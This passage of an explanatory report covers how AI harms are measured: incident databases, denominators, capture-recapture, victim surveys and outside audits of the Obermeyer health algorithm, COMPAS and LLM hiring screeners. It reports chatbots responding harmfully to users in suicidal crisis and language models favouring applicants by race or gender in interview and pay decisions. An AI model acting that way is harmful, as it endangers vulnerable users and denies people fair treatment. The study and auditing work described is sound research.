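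This protects users but makes mistakes harder to catch. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that some summaries did not match the underlying conversations. To measure a false-alarm rate, someone has to read real conversations, and rarer harms require reading more of them. Deleting old data also limits what researchers can study. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the study of trends had to use conversations that users had rated, which are not typical.

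Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the 0.076 per cent without the conversations, although Anthropic has published its prompts and rating scales, so another company could apply the same method to its own chatbot. OpenAI publishes aggregated data on how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses these data to show growth by region and changes in how often people use ChatGPT. The data can help estimate exposure, but they cannot help check a count of users in crisis.

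Some companies have begun to share a little more information. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation, published tests of how 77 versions of AI models respond to simulated users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic had given Transluce anonymised information about how real people seek mental health support from ChatGPT and Claude, and Transluce used it to make the simulated users more realistic. This did not provide an independent count of how many real users are in crisis.

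Moore and colleagues want companies to go further and share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. To verify a prevalence figure, an outside team would also need the definition used, the number of conversations searched and a random sample of those the classifier had passed as harmless. The team would not need the whole archive, because reading a few hundred flagged conversations in a secure setting would be enough to estimate what share of OpenAI's 0.07 per cent are real cases.

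## Estimating rates from incomplete counts

Researchers who cannot see users' conversations with a company's AI system have to rely on news stories, public complaints, court filings and the occasional statistic the company publishes. These sources record some of the harm but rarely how much the system was used. Researchers have to estimate both total harm and total use, and either estimate can be badly wrong.

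### Why counts rise

NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About three quarters of the increase in 2025 came from one company's scanning, so the 22-fold rise in reports does not show how much more common AI-generated abuse images became. Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and these contained nothing investigators could act on. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, Amazon had scanned the data for training its AI models and found known images of real victims. The category is also broad. NCMEC's *The work never stops* includes any files, chats or activity in which generative AI was connected to the exploitation. Just over 7,000 reports were of users generating or possessing AI-made material.

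A count of harms can rise because each use has become more harmful, because people use the system more, or because more of the harm is reported. Reporting can change a lot without anyone noticing. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a 2026 paper by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, describes six filters that a harm must pass to appear in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

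Suppose each of the six filters lets through half of the cases that reach it. The database would then contain 1.6 per cent of all cases. If each filter let through 60 per cent the next year, the database would contain 4.7 per cent, and the count would nearly triple even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

### Choosing the denominator

Even with a perfect count of harms, the rate depends on what counts as an opportunity for harm. A hospital could count every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation, or every patient visit in which an AI system was active (Santoro, 2026, *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*).

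The choice of denominator can determine whether care appears to be getting safer. For example, a hospital might install software that produces many more alerts per patient.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 20 | 30 | – |
| AI outputs | 1 million | 3 million | – |
| AI-assisted decisions | 100,000 | 150,000 | – |
| Patient visits involving AI | 20,000 | 20,000 | – |
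| Harms per million outputs | 20 | 10 | Halved |
| Harms per 100,000 decisions | 20 | 20 | None |
| Harms per 10,000 visits | 10 | 15 | Up by half |

A software company could accurately report that its product's rate of harm per output had halved, even though a patient's risk per hospital visit had risen by 50 per cent. The rate per visit is the relevant one for patients, while the rate per decision is more useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors are handling AI advice well.

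Practical difficulties also limit the choice. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, many of which no clinician sees, and current records rarely allow anyone to trace a patient's injury to a particular output. Most electronic records don't mark which decisions involved AI, although better logging could fix that. Visits are the easiest to count, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the diagnosis.

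Santoro also wants separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an overall rate can hide a rise in one of them. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of patients and starts with the same risk as everyone else. If its rate doubled while the rate among the other patients fell by 11 per cent, the overall rate would stay the same.

Known cases of AI discrimination in hiring also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes. Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but that doesn't show how many decisions AI influenced.

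### A framework for comparing two periods

Mengesha and colleagues try to make progress without exact rates by comparing two periods and asking whether harm grew faster than exposure. They start with a tightly worded question that has four parts:

- the subject, meaning who or what is at risk
- the opportunity, meaning what exposes them to the harm
- the risk event, meaning the harm to be counted
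- the timeframe

For self-harm, their question is roughly this: when American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many conversations per year does a chatbot encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them?

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best evidence available. In tier 1, the analyst uses a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. In tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, for example by multiplying a census figure by a survey result. In tier 3, experts give a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst moves to tier 4 and gives no estimate. The analyst gives the result the same confidence as the weaker of the two estimates.

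Incident databases normally give only a minimum count of harms. A language model searches them for matching cases and estimates how many harms each entry describes. If either of the periods being compared has fewer than three full matches, the search procedure does not report a trend.

The two trends place the harm in one of four classes:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
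|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the analyst can't determine either trend, the harm is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding because it shows which data are missing.

Comparisons between periods can be accurate even when the totals are not. If a source misses 95 per cent of cases in both years, its totals will be far too low, but the percentage growth between them will be right. This no longer holds when reporting changes, as the Amazon reports show. The classes also leave out the size of the problem. A harm can be classed as "mitigating" while the number of victims grows every year, as long as exposure grows faster.

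### The chatbot and self-harm case

No public source counts the conversations in the self-harm question, so Mengesha and colleagues built both estimates from tier 2 evidence. They started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale it up to all chatbots, and kept the roughly 18 per cent of users who are in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15 per cent for suicidal planning or intent, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

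To estimate how often chatbots responded badly, they used OpenAI's published tests of how its models respond to such conversations. They assumed that chatbots did so 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October, by which time OpenAI had updated GPT-5.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
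| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the class is "mitigating". To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 2, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values within roughly those limits and classified each draw. They reported that 58.6 per cent of the draws were "mitigating", 31.6 per cent "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent "escalating".

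With those inputs, the rate falls in about 82 per cent of the draws and rises in about 14 per cent. The framework deliberately lowers these figures by treating only the 68-point difference between them as classifiable and dividing it between the two classes in proportion. The 58.6 per cent is therefore lower than the model's probability that the rate fell.

The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a share of bad responses. If they overestimated the number of users by 50 per cent in both years, harm and exposure would both be 50 per cent too high and the rate would not change. The fall from 60 to 33 per cent depends almost entirely on the assumed shares of bad responses.

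Those shares come from test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often, the estimates would fall to 240,000 harmful responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, but the trend would be the same.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. A drop from 60 to 8 per cent is a cut of 87 per cent, but clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers. Using the clinicians' October figure would put the 2025 rate at about 40 per cent.

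Extending one company's figures to every chatbot adds uncertainty, because ChatGPT's share of use fell to about 60 per cent by late 2025. If the other chatbots accounted for 40 per cent of use throughout 2025 and had not improved, the overall rate would have been about 44 per cent. Some of those chatbots could be worse than this assumes. Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users in 2025, is popular with teenagers, and Mengesha and colleagues note that such products are designed to agree with their users.

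The rate still falls under each of these changes, so the evidence that it fell is stronger than the evidence for the totals. On the researchers' assumptions, the total number of harmful responses rose in 2025, but the monthly number was much lower in December than in July. Even if use grew by half between those months, the fall in the rate from 60 to 8 per cent would have cut the monthly number by four fifths.

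The number of harmful responses can also differ from the number of people harmed, because some users would have ignored a bad response and others may have come to harm after a good one. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for American cases and removed duplicates and general stories. They found one case of suicide in 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm in 2025. The true number of people harmed could be anywhere between these few cases and the millions of bad responses.

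The AI Incident Database did little to narrow the range. Its matching entries implied 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about a study of harmful chatbot characters and one about OpenAI's announcement of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the minimum and the main estimate both rise, but this agreement is weak evidence because both figures draw partly on the same announcement.

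### Harms that could not be classified

The framework works less well for deliberate harms, because attackers don't announce their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial firms suffered data breaches from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Verizon, a telecoms company that compiles breach data from investigators, insurers and police, recorded 117 breaches at such firms in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. Over the same period, breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and the size of the firm was unknown in most of them.

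The fall from 117 to 50 could therefore be noise. No source recorded which breaches involved AI, so the researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks did. They also didn't know how many attacks had failed, so they had no measure of exposure and abstained.

They also abstained on investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI). Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The researchers thought exposure to deepfake scams had probably risen even faster, which would have made the class "mitigating", but they had no reliable count of how many people scammers had approached. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database implied anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims in 2025, too wide a range to help.

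Wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error could not be classified for a different reason. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, all from lawsuits or press coverage. State and local police run most of the searches, but nobody compiles the total. This gap would be much easier to close than the one for cyberattacks, because the police know when they run a search and a law could require them to report it.

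### Phases borrowed from public health

Health agencies often have to act during an epidemic before they have reliable case numbers, so they assign the outbreak to a phase. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI incidents, using six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Each phase has a different suggested response, ranging from watching for early signs to compulsory reporting and audits.

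Before choosing a phase, they correct the incident counts by estimating how many recent incidents have yet to appear and dividing by a measure of exposure. Where publicity seems to matter, they also use Google searches to adjust for public attention.

Abraham and colleagues used driverless cars to test whether news-based counts could support this. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision, so the researchers compared those reports with entries in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't raise it much. When the researchers assigned a phase to each month using each source separately, the two sources gave the same phase in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. More than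 half of the months in the news-based record fell under "no evidenced occurrence", but none in the mandatory record did.

This is strong evidence against reading risk directly from news-based counts, at least for collisions, most of which are too minor to make the news. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should choose the phase, with the statistics as one input. As a demonstration, they used the incident database and their knowledge of the industry to identify when Waymo and Cruise had expanded or withdrawn. This identified changes in how many cars were on the road rather than how dangerous each car was. The test also wasn't blind, because the same paper analyses the mandatory reports.

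Deepfakes had no official record to check against. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that eight deepfake tools had received on the software site GitHub. After adjusting for exposure and public attention, they found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and described deepfakes as "endemic and unmitigated".

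That label depends heavily on judgement. A GitHub star doesn't show that anyone used a tool, and many people make deepfakes with commercial apps that have no GitHub page. Abraham and colleagues' own six-phase rules gave "endemic and mitigated", but they rejected that result because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk in a lasting way. Mengesha and colleagues looked at a narrower deepfake harm and abstained. Their caution seems better justified, since Abraham and colleagues themselves warn that without a true measure of exposure, the phases describe patterns of reporting rather than risk.

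The public may not notice such caveats. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale.

### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases nobody recorded. Biologists developed it to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

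Lists of cases can replace the two catches. Suppose hospital staff report 60 AI-related errors in a year, and a separate team that reviews patient records finds 40, of which 12 are also in the staff reports. The reviewers found 12 of the 60 errors that staff had reported, or one in five. If they were equally good at finding the others, their 40 errors are a fifth of the total:

estimated total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

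The staff and reviewers found 88 different errors between them, so they missed about 112.

*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) used the method to estimate how many people American police killed in 2015. It compared a list the Guardian had compiled from news reports with official death certificates. There were 487 deaths identified as police killings in both sources, 599 only on the news list and 36 only on the certificates. The estimated number missing from both was 599 × 36 / 487, or about 44, for a total of 1,166. The news list included 93 per cent of this total, and the official record only 45 per cent.

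The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on the other. Feldman and colleagues knew this might be false, because journalists and coroners both rely on the police for information. When they assumed a strong link between the lists, the estimated total rose only to 1,233, because the news list was already nearly complete.

AI incident databases break the assumption much more seriously. Suppose two databases hold 60 and 40 incidents, and 36 are in both because their editors read the same newspapers. Together they hold 64 different incidents, and the formula gives a total of 67, so only three would seem to be missing. Thousands of harms that no newspaper covered could exist without changing this estimate.

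Mengesha and colleagues believe that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on largely overlapping sources. Feldman and colleagues cite earlier research showing that separate news-based lists of police killings contained almost the same cases. The overlap between collections of AI incidents is hard to measure. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed 9,705 entries from three collections without removing incidents that appeared in more than one.

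*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that an estimate from two lists is too low when cases on one list are more likely to appear on the other, and too high when they are less likely to. The review recommends using at least three lists so that researchers can check for such links, but a third list doesn't always solve the problem. Jones, Hickman and colleagues examined lists of English drug users from treatment services, arrests and probation in *Recapture or Precapture?* (2014). The lists contained 192,551 people, and four statistical models that fitted the data equally well gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000.

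Part of the problem was that the services referred people to one another, which Jones and colleagues compare to setting aside some fish from the first catch and adding them to the second. The same problem would arise if hospital staff passed their error reports to the team reviewing the records.

Hospital records and complaints to the company might be a better pair of lists for chatbot harms, since psychiatrists and customer-service staff usually learn of cases in different ways. Researchers would need names or other identifying details to match individuals across the two lists, and both lists would have to use the same definition of harm. Even then, the lists would miss people who neither complained nor sought treatment, and if those people are a distinct group, the estimate would be too low.

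### Asking victims directly

A victim survey can reach people who never complained, because researchers put the same questions to a random sample of the population. They also know how many people they asked, which gives them the denominator for a rate. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms common enough to show up in a population sample, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, and for harms too private for people to report.

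Complaint figures can miss most victims. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys of American consumers between 2005 and 2017, which found that only about 4.8 per cent of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a type of consumer organisation. In 2025, the first year the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately, it received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). If those complaints also came from 4.8 per cent of victims, there would have been about 466,000 victims.

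The real number could easily be higher, because the 4.8 per cent covers complaints to any government body, and fewer victims would have gone to the FBI. The surveys also predate generative AI, and people may have become more or less willing to complain since then. Multiplying the losses the same way would give $18.6 billion, which is probably too high. Someone who loses their savings has more reason to complain than someone who loses $50, so the average complaint probably involves a larger loss than the average fraud.

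Victims also have to know that AI was involved. In 2025 about 4,400 of the 73,000 investment-fraud complaints (6 per cent) mentioned AI, but about 85 per cent concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The share that involved AI could lie almost anywhere between those figures. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI acknowledges its AI figures may be too low.

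Surveying the same victims would not fix this, because they may not know whether AI was used. Someone who believes they spoke to their grandson on the phone won't report a cloned voice, and someone fooled by a good human impersonator may blame AI. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking what happened, such as whether a caller sounded like a relative, and classifying the answers themselves. They would still need a recording or the scammer's files to be sure whether AI was used.

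Sexual deepfakes are even harder for victims to detect. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, where pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, then shared them in group chats. The girls had never used the app. A survey would miss any victim who hadn't found out because her images stayed in a chat she couldn't see.

The wording of the survey question also affects the estimate. Suppose one girl in a class of 30 is the victim of a deepfake and everyone in the class hears about it. If the question is whether this has happened to *you*, 1 pupil in 30 will say yes, but if it is whether this has happened to you or someone you know, all 30 will. A question about whether someone has *made* such an image would cover more cases than one about whether someone has *shared* it, but the victim is less likely to know the answer.

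Researchers need surveys of chatbot use to estimate exposure, but the results can differ widely. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information. In another survey, from October 2025, 35 per cent of adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. The second percentage is higher even though the activity sounds much narrower. The younger sample explains some of this, but respondents may also have counted any comforting conversation as mental health support.

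Memory errors can make survey estimates too low or too high. People forget minor events, but they also misdate memorable ones. If respondents asked about the past 12 months include everything from the past 15, the estimate will be about 25 per cent too high. Interviewing the same people every year helps, because researchers can discard events that a respondent already mentioned in the previous interview.

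When a survey asks about a rare harm, even a few mistaken reports can outnumber the true ones, just as a classifier's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections when the thing it looks for is rare. Follow-up questions about what happened can remove some of these errors.

Complaint figures remain useful because they arrive every year and cover the whole country. IC3, the FBI's online complaint centre, received a few thousand complaints a month in its early days and now averages a few thousand a day. Some of that growth reflects more crime, and some reflects more people knowing where to complain. A repeated survey that asked victims, in the same words each time, whether they had complained could help separate the two. If 5 per cent had complained in one year and 8 per cent in the next, a 60 per cent rise in complaints would be consistent with no change in the number of victims.

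## Testing a system from outside

An audit is a structured test of a system's behaviour or results, often by someone who did not build it. It can reveal a harm that no victim has noticed. For example, if a model rejects a job applicant because of her name, she will probably never find out, so she cannot report it in a survey or to a complaints office. An auditor can detect the bias by sending the model the same application under two names.

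### What each design holds constant

In a *matched-input test*, the auditor submits pairs of inputs that differ in one trait, such as the applicant's name. The model, the instructions and the rest of the application stay the same, so a consistent difference across many pairs must come from how the model responds to that trait. Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 job applications in which distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

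In a *simulated-user test*, the auditor creates accounts that follow a script and records what a service shows them. For example, two accounts could watch the same videos but state different ages. If the service then recommends different videos, the difference comes from the service, not from differences in taste between teenagers and adults. Because the auditor controls what the accounts do, some errors are also easy to prove. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes research on TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34 per cent of the videos it showed them, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos".

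The results of simulated-user tests depend on details such as session length, and a script may not match how real users behave. The tests show what the service would recommend to someone who behaved like the script, but not how many people behave that way or how the videos affect them.

In an *outcome audit*, the auditor compares the scores a system gave real people with what later happened to them. If two groups with the same score have different outcomes, the score means different things for each group. But the groups also differ in other ways, so the auditor needs more data to explain the difference in outcomes.

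### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known outcome audit concerns software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of them at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored in the top 3 per cent as candidates for its care programme.

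At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A matched-input test that changed only a patient's recorded race would have found no bias, because the algorithm did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing the scores with patients' health and with their costs. The scores were biased as a measure of health, but they predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

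The developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include poverty, mistrust, difficulty reaching a clinic and discrimination by doctors. So even accurate cost predictions underestimated how ill Black patients were.

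The researchers tested this explanation by training new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. These figures are probably a better guide to what a new algorithm could achieve than the 46.5 per cent from the simulated correction, because the simulation used health records from the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

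An outsider with only the scores could not have done any of this. An outsider who also had the costs would have concluded that the algorithm was fair.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores had similar *predictive value* for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates.

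The numbers in both analyses were correct. The table shows how this can happen, using two invented groups of 1,000 people with different reoffending rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 600 | 200 |
| Share of the high-risk who reoffend | 360 of 600 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Share of the low-risk who reoffend | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
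| Wrongly rated high risk, among people who don't reoffend | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Wrongly rated low risk, among people who reoffend | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

A rating means exactly the same thing in both groups, yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating. Redesigning the score can't remove the conflict, because the quantities are linked:

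false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × d

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and d is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates as high risk. For group A, the false-alarm rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9, or 40 per cent. If v is the same for both groups and p is not, the false-alarm rate or d must differ between them. Raising d in group B to 90 per cent, for instance, would increase its false-alarm rate only to 15 per cent. The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the score never raises a false alarm.

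Someone who cares about defendants being jailed unnecessarily will look at the false-alarm rate, while a judge who wants to know whether "high risk" means the same for every defendant will look at predictive value. Obermeyer and colleagues knew that a score can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so they also had to choose. They compared patients with equal scores because the hospital used the scores to decide whom to help.

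Both sides of the COMPAS dispute also relied on criminal records, which leave out people who committed crimes but were not caught. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the records will overstate how often that group reoffends, just as the cost data understated how ill Black patients were. More analysis of the same records would not reveal the error.

### Language models as recruiters

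Researchers have run matched-input tests on many of the language models that an employer could use to screen applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave models pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for the name, and asked for a yes or no on whether each applicant should get a phone interview for a real American job. Keita and colleagues had models estimate a salary for each applicant, recommend jobs and write a short assessment. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups.

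| Audit | Models | Applications | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, race | 14 | 24,024 pairs per model | From 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names to 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| Gao and colleagues, gender | 13 | 48,048 pairs per model | From 1.92 percentage points in favour of men to 5.80 in favour of women |
| Keita and colleagues, gender | 5 | 29,808 résumé versions | Salary estimates 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for men |

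In the interview test, only GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, significantly favoured white names, by almost the same margin as human employers. Seven of the 13 newer models clearly favoured Black names. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models to behave well. That is plausible, but their sample contained only one model from 2023, so the earlier bias could be peculiar to that model.

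The same model can favour women for interviews and men for pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models by asking several questions about identical résumés. The models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but some recommended paying them about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for men. Auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model's bias depending on whether they asked about hiring or pay.

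Results also depend on how the auditor indicates a person's identity. Besides changing the names, Keita and colleagues used words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions, to reflect how people often describe men and women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they gave both versions the same descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. This still raised the men's salary estimates in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect the effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap. The wording explained the rest, so the original figures overstate the effect of a man's name alone.

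Their comparisons between racial groups have a different weakness. When the researchers asked four of the models to identify an applicant's group, the models recognised the Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions almost every time but the white versions only 8 per cent of the time, mostly because they said they couldn't tell. A gap between Black and white applicants in this study may therefore be a gap between Black applicants and applicants of no obvious race.

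*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises two further studies that help explain the conflicting results. Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group could change the size and direction of the apparent bias. Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. They made 36 comparisons and, after correcting for that number, found no statistically significant differences. Without the correction, one or two would likely look significant by chance even if the models had no bias. Asking the models to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the names did.

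Laboratory prompts may also be too simple to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), cited by Keita and colleagues, found that instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. The models then favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points. Averages by race alone or gender alone can also hide bias. When An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, it gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

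An employer can't learn much about its own screening of job applicants from a published audit of a different model, or of the same model with different instructions. It would have to test its own system as used in practice, and test again after each change.

### From a biased output to a lost job

The applicants in these tests are invented, so no real person lost a job when a model rejected one. Most research on fairness also assesses systems rather than their effects on people. Rismani and colleagues found that 87.5 per cent of the fairness measures in their review assessed a model or its output.

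To estimate the harm to real applicants, an investigator would need to know how employers use the output. If 1,000 Black applicants applied to an employer that followed GPT-3.5-turbo's answers, the gap of 2.12 percentage points would mean about 21 fewer interviews for them. If one interview in ten led to a job, they would get about two fewer jobs. If recruiters reread every rejected application and ignored the model's answer, the applicants might lose no interviews or jobs. Similarly, a low salary estimate would reduce a woman's pay only if it affected the employer's offer.

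The average gap also does not show how many individual decisions changed. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, accepting only the white-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs produces the gap of 2.12 points. Some of these answers may have changed for reasons specific to a name and unrelated to race.

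Auditors can apply the same method to a real rejection if they have the application, the model and the employer's exact settings. They could resubmit the application under many white-sounding and Black-sounding names. If the model accepted nearly all the applications with white-sounding names and rejected nearly all the others, that would be strong evidence that the applicant's name caused the rejection. The auditors would still have to show that the applicant would otherwise have got the job. Outside a lawsuit such as *Mobley v. Workday*, they would need the employer's cooperation to do all this.

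Human review doesn't necessarily correct a biased output. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made the enrolment decision for many of the patients the algorithm flagged, and 19.2 per cent of those enrolled were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised it to 29.2 per cent, so the doctors had removed very little of the bias. Experiments that randomly assign people to decide with or without a system's advice can measure its effect on decisions more directly.

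### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls this the world's first law requiring such audits of commercial products to be published. The auditor calculates the share of each racial and gender group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 0.8, the minimum under the rule of thumb used in discrimination testing. However, the law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require testing for bias by age or disability.

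Few employers have published audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one, although nearly all of them use software to track applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since employers have wide latitude to decide whether their tools fall under it, and some may have no jobs in the city. The researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

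The published audits also reveal little about discrimination by a particular employer. Of these audits, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8, but the law allows auditors to pool data from many employers that use the same tool. A company can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. In 16 per cent of the audits, the auditor used test data instead of real applications, and in some of these the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random.

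For tools that score applicants, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers often use a much higher cutoff. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, and 12 per cent of the men and 8 per cent of the women reach it, the ratio of interview rates is 0.67.

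Missing data create even more uncertainty, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If a tool selects half of the men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.9. But if it also rejected 50 people who hadn't stated their sex, and all of them were women, it selected 45 of 150 women and the ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst-case calculation to the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

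Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. Enforcement may become more likely because the responsible agency has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a data analysis unit. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making as one of the agency's priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

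### Audits under the EU Digital Services Act

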